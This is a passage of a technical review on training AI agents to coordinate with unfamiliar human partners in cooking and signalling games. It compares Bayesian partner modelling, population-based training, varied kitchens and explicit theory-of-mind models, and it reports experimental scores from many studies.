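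$$V(h_t)=\max_{a^R}\sum_{a^H}P(a^H\mid h_t)\,\mathbb E\big[R(s_t,a^H,a^R)+V(h_{t+1})\big]$$

where $a^R$ is the agent's action. The training score is an average over such histories, so a policy can maximise it only by choosing a best action after every history that it might encounter. If each partner responds only to the current situation, that choice depends on nothing but the situation and the posterior. The network doesn't have to contain the formula, but it will lose reward if it ignores evidence that should change its action.

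The population therefore serves as the prior. In Fictitious Co-Play, a third of the partners are untrained networks, so the ideal agent starts each game expecting a one-in-three chance that its partner acts at random. MEP draws difficult partners more often, which gives them a higher prior probability. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) suggests adjusting the prior in this way, based on the agent's performance, to make a learned strategy more sensitive to risk.

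A designer could also build the population from an explicit partner model, by drawing each partner's goal from the model's prior and choosing its actions by the rule with $\beta$. The ideal trained agent would then act exactly like an ideal planner that used the model directly. Either way, the agent's behavior depends on the designer's assumptions about people, whether they are built into simulated partners or written as a formula.

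*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to partners and opponents, and points out that the ideal agent gathers information about others only if it expects this to bring more reward later in the game. A static generalist can therefore be the best policy for some populations, such as the one in which nine cooks in ten keep right and watching a partner loses more reward than it gains. A network can learn this policy without representing its partner.

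### Do trained networks reach the ideal?

Ortega and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the general argument for *meta-learning*, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In one of their examples, a network learns to predict coin tosses from training sequences that each come from a coin with a different hidden bias. If all biases are equally likely, the best estimate of the chance of heads after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads is $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$, so the order of the tosses doesn't matter. A network with 20 memory cells, trained on sequences of ten tosses without being given this formula, arranged its memory much like a program that keeps only the two counts. Researchers call this *amortised* inference because the heavy calculation happens once, during training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the resulting networks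 as behaving as if they performed Bayesian inference.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on 14 tasks with known ideal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four required choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents. The researchers could also translate a network's memory into the ideal agent's running totals and recover nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks also kept irrelevant details such as the order of events.

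Finding information about a partner in a network's memory does not show that the agent has learned to use it. In some tasks, the researchers could match the memory of an *untrained* network to the ideal agent's totals almost as well as that of a trained one. A large random network with feedback tends to hold a distinct trace of everything it receives, including information about the partner.

More recent evidence comes from a game with other players, though not one in which an agent helps a person. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each opponent reacted only to the previous round, with its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. When a trained agent then played specific opponents, it adapted within the game and reached the best response to each.

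### The signalling game

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) uses a game in which adapting is clearly worthwhile. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, A to D. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then sees the number. Alice can pass too, but suppose she always signals and keeps to a one-to-one code, with all 24 codes equally likely.

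Bob learns nothing about the code from seeing the first signal. A guess has a one-in-four chance of being right and is worth −0.5 on average, so he should pass. When a second signal appears, three numbers remain and a guess is worth −1/3 on average, so he should pass again. When a third appears, two numbers remain and a guess is worth 0 on average. After that round he knows the entire code, because the last pair follows by elimination. An ideal Bob therefore averages 0 points in the three rounds where these signals first appear and earns 1 point in every other round, for a total of about 13.

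For a Bob without memory, all 24 codes are possible again in every round. Any guess is worth −0.5, so the best he can do is pass 16 times and score 0.

The table gives expected scores for this pool and for two smaller ones. In the two-code pool, the codes differ only in which of two signals means 2 and which means 3. The middle row is for a Bob who remembers the game but always picks one code at random from those that fit what he has seen, and uses it to guess.

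| Bob's policy | One code | Two codes | 24 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| Commits to one fitting code | 16 | 15 | 12.2 |
| No memory | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Memory is worth 7 points with two codes and 13 with all 24, so a more varied pool gives Bob a stronger reason to adapt. But Ni and colleagues saw a trained agent adapt less as the pool grew. They used MEP to generate pools of Alices, trained a single Bob with each pool, and tested it with Alices it had never met. With a small pool, it did about as well as their own method, which infers Alice's intentions and then selects a specialist Bob. With larger pools, it fell behind and settled into a static generalist. (In Overcooked, a single agent did continue to improve with larger pools, though less than their method did.)

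Ni and colleagues describe the generalist as a local optimum, a policy that is easy to learn and that small changes don't improve. The scoring may explain how training gets stuck there. Guessing scores better than passing on average only if Bob is right more than half the time, and at the start of training he is right about a quarter of the time. He therefore learns to pass before his memory is good enough to be useful. Once he always passes, he scores 0 whatever he remembers, so training can no longer use the reward to improve his memory. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the PPO assistant's failure in much the same way.

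### What the equivalence needs

The agent needs enough memory to keep the evidence about its partner that still matters. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks with too little memory fell short of the ideal. The CoMeDi agent that played Overcooked with people chose its actions from its current view alone, so the argument doesn't apply to it, however varied its training was. The signalling game needs very little memory. Bob can be in only 113 states of knowledge about the code, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the failure with large pools.

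The people an agent meets must also resemble the population it trained on. Ortega and colleagues show that if the true partner had prior probability $p$, an ideal predictor's total loss over the game is at most $\log_2(1/p)$ bits more than that of a predictor given the partner's identity. This bound is 4.6 bits for one of 24 equally likely codes, about 10 bits for a partner who makes up a thousandth of the population, and infinite for a partner who isn't in the population.

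Suppose an Alice uses signal A for both 1 and 2. If a program includes only one-to-one codes, every code on its list will have probability zero once A has meant both numbers. Its designer can prevent this by allowing for occasional errors, which is part of what $\beta$ does in inverse planning. A trained network will still produce some action, but the equivalence doesn't determine which, because the network's behaviour outside the training data depends on how it generalises.

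Weis and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in the prisoner's dilemma. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation and took a larger share of the reward by pushing the frozen agent to cooperate on unfair terms. The frozen agent had practised only with opponents that reacted to the previous round, so it had never met one that steered its behaviour over a whole game.

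General assumptions about people can't always make up for a lack of experience with them. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) prove that even if all members of a population respond sensibly to their partners and cooperate well with one another, an outsider isn't guaranteed to be able to cooperate with them. The members may recognise each other by an arbitrary handshake, and in the worst case, the number of recorded games an outsider needs grows exponentially with the handshake's length. This limits explicit models too, since reasoning about goals won't reveal an arbitrary handshake.

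Finally, training has to find the best policy, or something close to it. Zintgraf and colleagues measured how far training can fall short in Treasure Hunt, a game in which two players collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. One scripted partner collects only one colour, another collects only the other, and a third alternates. To score well, a player must work out what the partner will collect and go after the rest. A policy that could not adapt averaged 1.3 points, a recurrent network that learned from reward alone averaged 7.7, and Zintgraf and colleagues' own agent averaged 10.1. Their agent has a separate network that maintains a belief about the partner and learns by predicting the partner's future actions.

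All three agents practised with the same partners, so the gap between 7.7 and 10.1 does not come from a better prior. Both adaptive agents also had memory, and both learned the ideal strategy in a simpler game with three types of opponent. Prediction probably helped in Treasure Hunt because it gave the agent feedback on every action its partner took, whereas reward reflects the partner's type only indirectly. Better training might close such a gap, but we can't tell from the equivalence how much practice that would take.

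### Whole policies, goals and beliefs

The posterior in the equivalence is over complete partner policies, which specify what a partner does but not why. If a cook who wants a plate and a cook who wants a clean towel always act alike in training, their policies are the same, and neither the training data nor the reward can distinguish the two goals. The agent does not need to distinguish them as long as its partners and kitchens stay the same, because a partner's goal affects the score only through the partner's actions.

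The difference can matter in a new situation. Suppose a person always fetches plates from the left side of the kitchen, and somebody then moves the plates to the right. A model with separate goals and beliefs can predict that she'll go right if she saw the move and left if she didn't, because it keeps her goal fixed and changes only her belief. An agent that has learned only that some partners go left has no basis for predicting either, unless it has trained in kitchens where things move and partners sometimes don't see it.

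Separating goals from beliefs also lets a model combine them. Five goals and ten possible beliefs make 50 combinations. A list of complete policies needs up to 50 entries, while a designer who lists goals and beliefs separately needs only 15 entries and a planning rule to cover every combination, including those nobody has seen. This advantage depends on the planning rule being roughly right. If people in the new kitchen act from habit instead of planning, the model will make confident but wrong predictions.

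### Inferring a partner's type

Some designs use an explicit posterior over policies without modelling the goals and beliefs behind them. They come from research on *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent joins teammates it has never practised with. As Zintgraf and colleagues explain, *type-based* methods assume that a partner belongs to one of several types, which an expert defines or a program learns from data. Each type is a complete policy. The agent multiplies the prior for each type by the probability that this type would have acted as the partner did, as in the first formula of this section.

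Ni and colleagues describe several systems of this general kind. One builds a library of strategies from hand-written rules and trained agents, and looks for the strategy that best explains the partner's recent actions. Another extracts strategies from recordings of human pairs and blends them. A third trains a specialist best response for each group of partners and uses Bayes' rule during the game to choose which specialist plays.

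This makes the inference easy to follow, since the posterior consists of one number per type. It also avoids having to train a network to do the updating, which the single Bob failed to learn. But each specialist acts as if its partner were one particular type, so switching between specialists doesn't always work well when the type is uncertain. In the signalling game, Bob scores about 0.8 points below the ideal if he commits to one code that fits the evidence, because he guesses when he should pass. No specialist would pass, since each one acts as if the code were known.

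That loss may be small in practice. In Treasure Hunt, an agent that acted on a random sample from its belief about the partner scored 10.2, about the same as the agent that used the whole belief. The list of types is a more serious limitation. If a partner mixes two strategies or follows one that isn't on the list, the agent still divides all of its probability among the listed types.

### Machine Theory of Mind

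*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the list with a network, ToMnet, that learns how agents behave from observations of many of them. One part of ToMnet condenses records of an agent's past episodes into a short string of numbers that characterises the agent. A second part tracks what the agent has done in the current episode, and a third predicts what it will do next. The paper describes the trained weights as the prior, because they encode what the agents in training had in common, and the numbers for a particular agent as the posterior.

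"Machine Theory of Mind" first tested this with agents that moved at random in a maze. Each agent had its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one population, nearly every agent strongly preferred a single action, while in another, the agents were much more erratic. By Bayes' rule, after seeing an agent move left once, an observer should expect it to move left again with probability 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. ToMnet's predictions closely matched those given by Bayes' rule for the population it had trained on, and were worse for agents from a different population. When trained on both populations together, it learned to infer which one an agent came from.

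ToMnet also learned to predict goal-directed agents without access to their rewards. Each agent preferred one of four objects, but 20% of the agents were penalized so heavily for each step that they generally took whatever was nearest. If an agent had made a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet inferred its preference with less confidence and predicted that it would again choose something close. Inverse planning that models rewards and movement penalties separately would lead to much the same conclusions.

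Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether ToMnet could predict the behavior of agents with false beliefs. They trained agents that could see only part of a maze, and sometimes swapped the objects around after an agent had seen them. When a swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet still predicted that the agent would usually return to where it had last seen its preferred object, even though ToMnet itself could see the whole maze. It made the same kind of prediction even when its own training had included no swaps. By learning to predict many agents across many mazes, ToMnet had therefore learned to do something like distinguish what is true from what an agent has seen. It did so imperfectly, predicting that distant swaps would affect agents slightly more than they did.

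Unlike a list of types, the numbers ToMnet uses to describe agents vary continuously, so it can place an unfamiliar agent between familiar ones. In one population, it separated agents that follow the left-hand wall from those that follow the right-hand wall, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. But the numbers aren't labelled, so to make ToMnet report what an agent believed, the researchers had to train it on belief reports that the simulated agents had learned to give. People rarely provide such reports, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this method would scale to the real world. ToMnet also never acted on its predictions, so these experiments couldn't show whether they would make it a better partner.

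## What agents learn from varied partners and varied environments

An agent may score well with unfamiliar partners because it has worked out what each one is like, or only because differences between partners don't disrupt it much. Several experiments try to distinguish these explanations by changing the partner and checking whether the agent's behavior changes in response.

### An agent that assigns the jobs

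Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a network with memory to play Overcooked with partners that worked at different speeds. Each partner could fill pots or serve soup, and waited between one and nine time steps between actions, depending on the partner and the job. The network had an extra action that set its partner's job. Training did not reward it for predicting the partner.

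The agent learned to give partners the job they were faster at. It outscored both a network without memory and one with memory that had practised with only one partner. The researchers then replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game, swapping a cook that filled pots quickly for one that served quickly. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent had the new partner spend most of its time serving. The kitchen and the recipe had not changed, so the new orders must have come from what the agent had seen of its partner. Up to half of its training games had included such a switch.

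Simple classifiers could also read a partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and they became more accurate as the game went on. When Mon-Williams and colleagues took away the agent's power to assign jobs, the classifiers did considerably worse, even worse than on the network that had practised with a single partner. So a network learned to keep track of its partners only when they varied and the information was useful for some decision, as the argument about ideal agents predicts. The single-partner network had never needed to distinguish between partners, so the classifiers were probably reading leftover information of the kind that Mikulik and colleagues found in untrained networks.

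An agent cannot switch a person to another job by pressing a button. In ordinary Overcooked, an agent can still influence its partner by taking a job itself, but it probably gains less reward from knowing the partner's speed.

In another experiment, the agent could see only its own square, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. Its partners prepared onions and acted randomly to varying degrees. The agent delivered 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a similar network trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling, but the scores fit the other explanation equally well. The agent might simply have learned to check the pot more often because its training partners were unreliable.

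### Swapping partners to compare populations

In 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University used a similar switch to compare whole training populations. They trained an agent with memory on each population. It then played some games with one partner throughout, and others in which a second partner took over halfway. If $J_{ii}$ is the average score when partner $i$ stays and $J_{ij}$ is the score when partner $j$ replaces it, the loss from the swap is

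$$\Delta_{ij}=J_{ii}-J_{ij}$$

and the researchers averaged this over all pairs of partners from the training population.

Suppose a static generalist earns 60 points per half with one cook and 40 with another. Without a swap it earns 120 or 80, an average of 100. With a swap it earns 100 in either order, so the average loss is zero. An agent that has adapted to the first cook may carry the wrong expectations into the second half and earn 15 points less there, which lowers its average with a swap to 85. This loss is a sign that it had been modelling its partner.

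Four of the five populations came from the existing methods Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP. HSP gives each partner random preferences for events such as picking up a dish. The researchers built the fifth population with a quality-diversity search, which sorts teams into a grid of 1,000 cells by how many onions and dishes a cook picks up and how many ingredients it puts in the pot. The search tries to fill each cell with the best team of that kind. The table gives averages over six kitchens. The last column is the agent's score with unfamiliar simulated partners, scaled so that kitchens are comparable.

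| Population | Spread of jobs done | Variance in skill | Loss from the swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The population with the widest spread of jobs produced the worst agent. That agent scored a little higher when its partner changed, which suggests it was ignoring the differences between partners. Across the five populations, the loss from changing partners had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, compared with 0.3 for variance in skill and −0.4 for the spread of jobs.

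Five populations are too few to establish a ranking. Two random orderings of five items correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The correlation for the spread of jobs is negative only because of the quality-diversity population. Without that population, it rises to 0.2, and the correlation for the swap measure falls to 0.4.

The search that produced the quality-diversity population started from one pretrained cook and altered only the last layer of the network, so its members behaved differently but were nearly equal in skill. The population therefore lacked the weaker partners that had helped so much in Strouse and colleagues' experiments, which could explain much of the poor result. HSP, meanwhile, had an advantage because the benchmark that supplied the test partners trains them as HSP does, by giving each one random preferences.

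The swap measure can mislead in both directions. A replacement cook takes over a kitchen that another cook has left in disorder, and may get stuck whether or not the agent models its partner. An agent that recognises a new cook within a few steps would lose almost nothing from a swap, even though it would be the best at modelling partners. The study still provides a clear counterexample to the assumption that more varied behaviour always makes a better training population. This fits Ni and colleagues' results with larger pools in the signalling game.

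### Choosing partners by how predictable they are

Some partners are different from the rest without being any use to learn from. A cook that presses buttons at random is unlike every other cook, but an agent gains little by watching it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, therefore selected partners by how well an observer could predict them. The observer is a network that watches self-play agents as they train and learns to predict their next action and their current intention. Each saved version of an agent gets the score

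$$\sigma=-\frac{1}{M}\sum(\ell_a+\ell_g)$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_g$ are the observer's errors on actions and intentions, and $M$ is the number of recorded games. Each error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what really happened. Counting actions alone, a cook whose every move the observer expected with probability 0.9 scores about −0.1 per move. A cook that picks among the six actions at random scores about −1.8.

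The method sorts the cooks into groups by predictability score, and when the pool is full it discards the oldest member of the largest group. The pool therefore keeps cooks with a range of predictability, not just the most predictable ones, and within each group it favours versions from later in training. The method uses the observer only to choose the partners. The assisting agent then trains on the finished pool in the usual way.

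Nguyen and colleagues tested this in two kitchens. With a proxy human, their agent averaged 277 points in Asymmetric Advantages and 114 in Coordination Ring, compared with 255 and 105 for the best of four other methods. Without predicting intentions, it still led in the first kitchen (261) but fell slightly behind in the second (103). When its partners were scripted cooks, predicting intentions made no real difference.

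A simpler explanation for the gain is that the new pools had fewer poor performers. The Fictitious Co-Play pool had 12 among its 36 partners, while the new pools had only five or seven, so the agent spent more of its practice with cooks worth cooperating with. To show that predictability itself matters, the researchers would have to compare pools with the same number of weak cooks.

### Practising with an erratic copy

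Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, did without a population. Their method, E3T, trains an agent with a partner that is partly a copy of the agent and partly random:

$$\pi_p=(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e+\epsilon\,\pi_r$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the agent's own current policy, $\pi_r$ picks each of the six actions with equal probability, and $\epsilon$ is the weight on $\pi_r$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and the agent would step up with probability 0.9, its partner steps up with probability $0.7\times0.9+0.3/6=0.68$. The partner is therefore as competent as the agent, except for the mistakes that random actions introduce.

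E3T also has a module that reads the partner's recent actions, along with the situations in which it took them, and predicts its next action. The agent uses this prediction when choosing its own action. Yan and colleagues prove that if the predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon_m$, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_m\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with an agent that knows the partner's policy, where $\alpha$ is the largest reward available in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. This guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of one percentage point allows a loss of $198\alpha$, which is more than the $100\alpha$ that a perfect team could earn in total.

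Training teaches the prediction module little about individual partners, even though the module looks like a partner model. At any point there is only one kind of partner, an erratic copy of the agent. The module can learn what a cook like the agent usually does next. But training never includes two competent cooks with lasting differences in habit, such as one that always walks clockwise and another that always walks anticlockwise, so the module gains nothing from remembering which kind the agent is playing with.

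Even so, E3T has done well in other researchers' tests, except in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, described below. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that E3T beat every other method tested except the paper's own. E3T beat PACE, which rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner. PACE did no better than ordinary training with a population because it took too long to form a belief about its partner. In a short game, an agent that can cope with any partner from the first step can outscore one that is still identifying its partner.

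### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went further and kept ordinary self-play, with no added noise and no population. They varied the kitchens. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn at random from a large set $\mathcal M$, their agent maximises

$$\mathbb E_{m\sim\mathcal M}\big[J(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

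The researchers first tried this in a small game on an open grid. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points while they stand on different goal squares. When the squares never move, separately trained self-play agents can settle on clashing conventions, with some always going up and others always going down. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play handled this by practising with both kinds, but it failed when the researchers moved the goals. An agent that had practised with random starting positions and goals did well with new partners even on the original grid, which it had never seen. It scored 0.931 there, compared with 0.955 for a player that always responded perfectly. When the goals keep moving, always going up is no longer useful, so the agent has to learn a rule that works wherever the goals are, such as taking the square the other player is leaving free.

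For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, and rotates the result. It can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They excluded the five originals from training and used them as tests, along with 100 other new kitchens. Their agent had the best cross-play scores in both sets. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, each trained in a single kitchen, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens.

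Those zeros have little to do with partners, because an agent that has learned to walk to the third square from the left and press a button will fail in a rearranged kitchen even with an ideal teammate. But they do show how narrow the usual experiments are, since a household robot would be of little use if it needed retraining whenever somebody moved the plates. When the researchers gave their agent 100 million more steps of practice in one standard kitchen, it improved there but got worse in the new ones.

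Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent had never trained in either kitchen, yet it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in them (p < 0.001). E3T, which had also trained in them, scored highest. But people rated the cross-environment agents as better partners on seven questions about cooperation, and the version with extra practice was rated significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). People found the cross-environment agent the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think its habit of getting out of the way lowered its score, since giving way to someone with a poor plan lets them carry it out.

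An agent can give way without modelling anyone, because it only needs to see where the other cook is. This agent had also practised only with a copy of itself, so it had even less need than E3T to remember what its partner was like. Zhang and colleagues later tested this with a classifier that could identify a partner's stage of training from their own agent's memory. The classifier found no such signal in an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method. People may therefore think an agent is adapting to them when it is only giving way.

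### Kitchens in which the agent has to infer something

All this fits the finding by Gessler and colleagues that much of the difficulty in the original Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. While playing with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, they noticed that a person could stall one in Cramped Room just by leaving plates on several counters. The agent would stand in a corner or repeatedly put down an onion and pick it up.

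A guessing game isolates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of its two bulbs, an even-numbered one for one animal and an odd-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need a convention, since the bulb reveals the animal whichever button Alice presses. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed perfectly with all the self-play Alices. He didn't need to model Alice because he had seen all the bulbs in training.

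Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where experience of unusual situations should not be enough. Cooks can see only what is near them, and only one of them can see which recipe to make. In the first type of kitchen, that cook can press a button that displays the recipe but lowers the score. The second type has no button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they go. The third has neither the button nor this feedback, so the other cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses. The table gives scores for the simpler version of each type, first for agents paired with their own copies and then in cross-play. Scores can be negative because mistakes lose points.

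| Training method | Recipe button | Feedback on deliveries | Demonstration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from varied situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Random relabelling | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents invented private signals that strangers could not read, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the demonstration kitchen, starting from varied situations tripled the cross-play score, so unfamiliar situations still caused a good part of the problem there. Varied starts helped much less in the other two kitchens. No method's cross-play score came close to its self-play score in the kitchen where partners have to agree on a code during the game.

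The Fictitious Co-Play agents are the most relevant to the comparison with explicit models, because they had a memory and practised with partners that used different signals. This setup repeats the signalling game in a kitchen, and the agents again failed to learn the codes. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and think a larger one might help. Varied practice looked like a good substitute for inference in the original kitchens partly because those kitchens required so little inference.

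### Varying both

Training in varied kitchens removes conventions that depend on the layout, but other conventions can survive. Zhang and colleagues used a game in which two players have to reach the same one of two goals. Wherever the goals are, the players need a rule for choosing between them, and two separately trained agents may learn different rules. An agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped well with new goal positions, but when it also had a new partner, it scored only about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own agent.

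Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, follows the Fictitious Co-Play recipe but trains both the partners and the new agent in many generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety with standard networks and got poor results. Their own network has the additional task of predicting, at every step, the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. Doing this well requires anticipating what the partner will do, so the network gets the same kind of extra feedback as Zintgraf and colleagues' Treasure Hunt agent. Cross-play scores dropped clearly when the researchers removed this task. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) had combined the two kinds of variety differently, by selecting both kitchens and partners during training, and also reported good results with people in new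 kitchens.

The trained network predicted its human partners' movements much better than chance, and more accurately when the person was playing well. It also consistently treated weak and strong partners differently. From 8,000 games, Zhang and colleagues identified situations that recurred with partners from early, middle and late in training. The agent's choices depended on the partner's stage more than chance would explain, in all five kitchens and for every agent tested (p < 0.001). In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot further up contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent drops the onion in the nearest pot, since the partner will probably bring the last one. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

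This is better evidence of modelling than a swap test, because the situation is the same and only the partner's history differs. The result came from a population that was not especially diverse. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the population averaged 0.299, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for CoMeDi, whose agents did worse with people. The methods differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but like the swap experiment, this suggests that a population's diversity does not reliably predict what kind of agent it produces.

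### Blocking parts of the game

Generated kitchens require a designer who can rebuild the environment. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gets a similar effect by declaring certain states of the game off limits to the partners. A partner loses points for coming close to a blocked state $\tilde s$:

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state has a cook at the top of Coordination Ring, the partner learns to go round the bottom. It still wants to deliver soup, so its behaviour is odd but purposeful, unlike E3T's random slips. The program gradually stops blocking states that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate. The main agent plays the normal game, half the time with its own copy and half the time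 with these partners, and nobody tells it what is blocked.

In one game, four players have to spread out over four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. The main agent averaged 957 points in cross-play, close to the 982 it averaged with copies of itself. The next best method averaged 236. The Overcooked results were less one-sided. The table gives cross-play scores for three kitchens.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
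|---|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 160 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 140 |
| Cross-environment self-play | 52 | 175 | 81 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 105 |
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 10 |

The state-blocking agents also scored highest with 40 human players in all five standard kitchens. The researchers tuned their own method's settings to each environment, which may have widened its lead. The other methods' order is hard to reconcile with Jha and colleagues' results, in which cross-environment self-play beat Fictitious Co-Play, and E3T did best with people. Rankings in this field evidently depend a good deal on who runs the comparison and which partners they use.

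Like E3T, the method includes a module that predicts the partner's next action. In Counter Circuit, removing this module lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 142, while removing the blocked partners lowered it to 38. Most of the gain therefore came from practising with those partners, and only a little from predicting the partner's actions. A better partner model may not add much in Coordination Ring, where the agent scores 316 with strangers and 333 with its own copies, but the same gap is 78 points in Counter Circuit.

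## How much data, computation and prior knowledge each approach needs

A computer can play both cooks in Overcooked, so agents can practice without people. Fictitious Co-Play trains 32 partners this way, for a billion steps each, before the assisting agent starts to learn. Bayesian Delegation needs no practice, but a designer must first write down the recipe's sub-tasks and a way of planning each one. Either method can be called *sample-efficient* (achieving a lot with little data), depending on which data one counts.

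Each approach may need up to four kinds of input. *Simulated practice* is the number of steps the agent plays with artificial partners. *Human data* is recorded play by real people, which is slow and expensive to collect. *Observations of the new partner* are what the agent must see that person do before its help improves. *Written knowledge* is what a designer supplies by hand, such as a list of goals or a model of the kitchen.

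### Three ways to learn about a driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct comparison of learning with and without a theory of mind. In its driving simulation, a robot car starts behind a car driven by a simulated person and earns reward mainly for moving ahead without a collision. The robot car does best by edging to one side so that the person makes room, which requires predicting the person's reaction.

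The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the driver weighs five things, including distance from other cars, position in the lane and forward progress, and learns only the weights from recorded driving. The black-box learner is a neural network that predicts the driver's moves without assuming anything about their purpose. One version learned from the same kind of recordings, and another kept collecting new data by driving with the person. A model-free learner did not predict the driver's moves.

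When the driver behaved as the theory assumed, the theory-of-mind learner needed the least data and scored highest. The interactive black-box learner scored almost as well but needed about 100 times as much data. The black-box learner trained only on recordings never learned to pass, probably because its own manoeuvres provoked reactions that the recordings did not contain. The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than the black-box learners and still did worse. It also had to learn how cars move, which was built into the other learners, but training it alone on the road first did not help much.

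Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways without telling the theory-of-mind learner.

| How the driver differs from the theory | Which learner does better |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots, dislikes cars in them, swerves early, or has weaker controls (four separate tests) | Theory of mind |
| Minds cars alongside less than cars ahead or behind, or the reverse | Black box, after 900 samples |
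| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box, after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops when a car comes close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

The first row is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the theory's errors hardly mattered on this road. A car passing from behind was almost never in the driver's blind spot, and the early swerving had no effect because both cars started in the same lane. In a further test, the researchers used models trained on the original driver to predict the changed drivers, without retraining. The theory-of-mind model did better than the black box every time, even with drivers for whom a retrained black box would have done much better.

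Every driver in this study was simulated, and no learner practised with a varied population. A population of realistic simulated drivers would make the extra samples much easier to collect, since hundreds of thousands of encounters with real drivers would be impractical.

### Assuming that people are fairly competent

The assumption that people usually do a task reasonably well can replace human data. The usual rule with $\beta$ makes this assumption but treats every departure from the best action as an independent random error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has walked to work by route A for four days although route B is better. An observer who uses the rule and already knows the person's goal learns nothing from those four days and still predicts route B.

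Their alternative applies the rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

$$P(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

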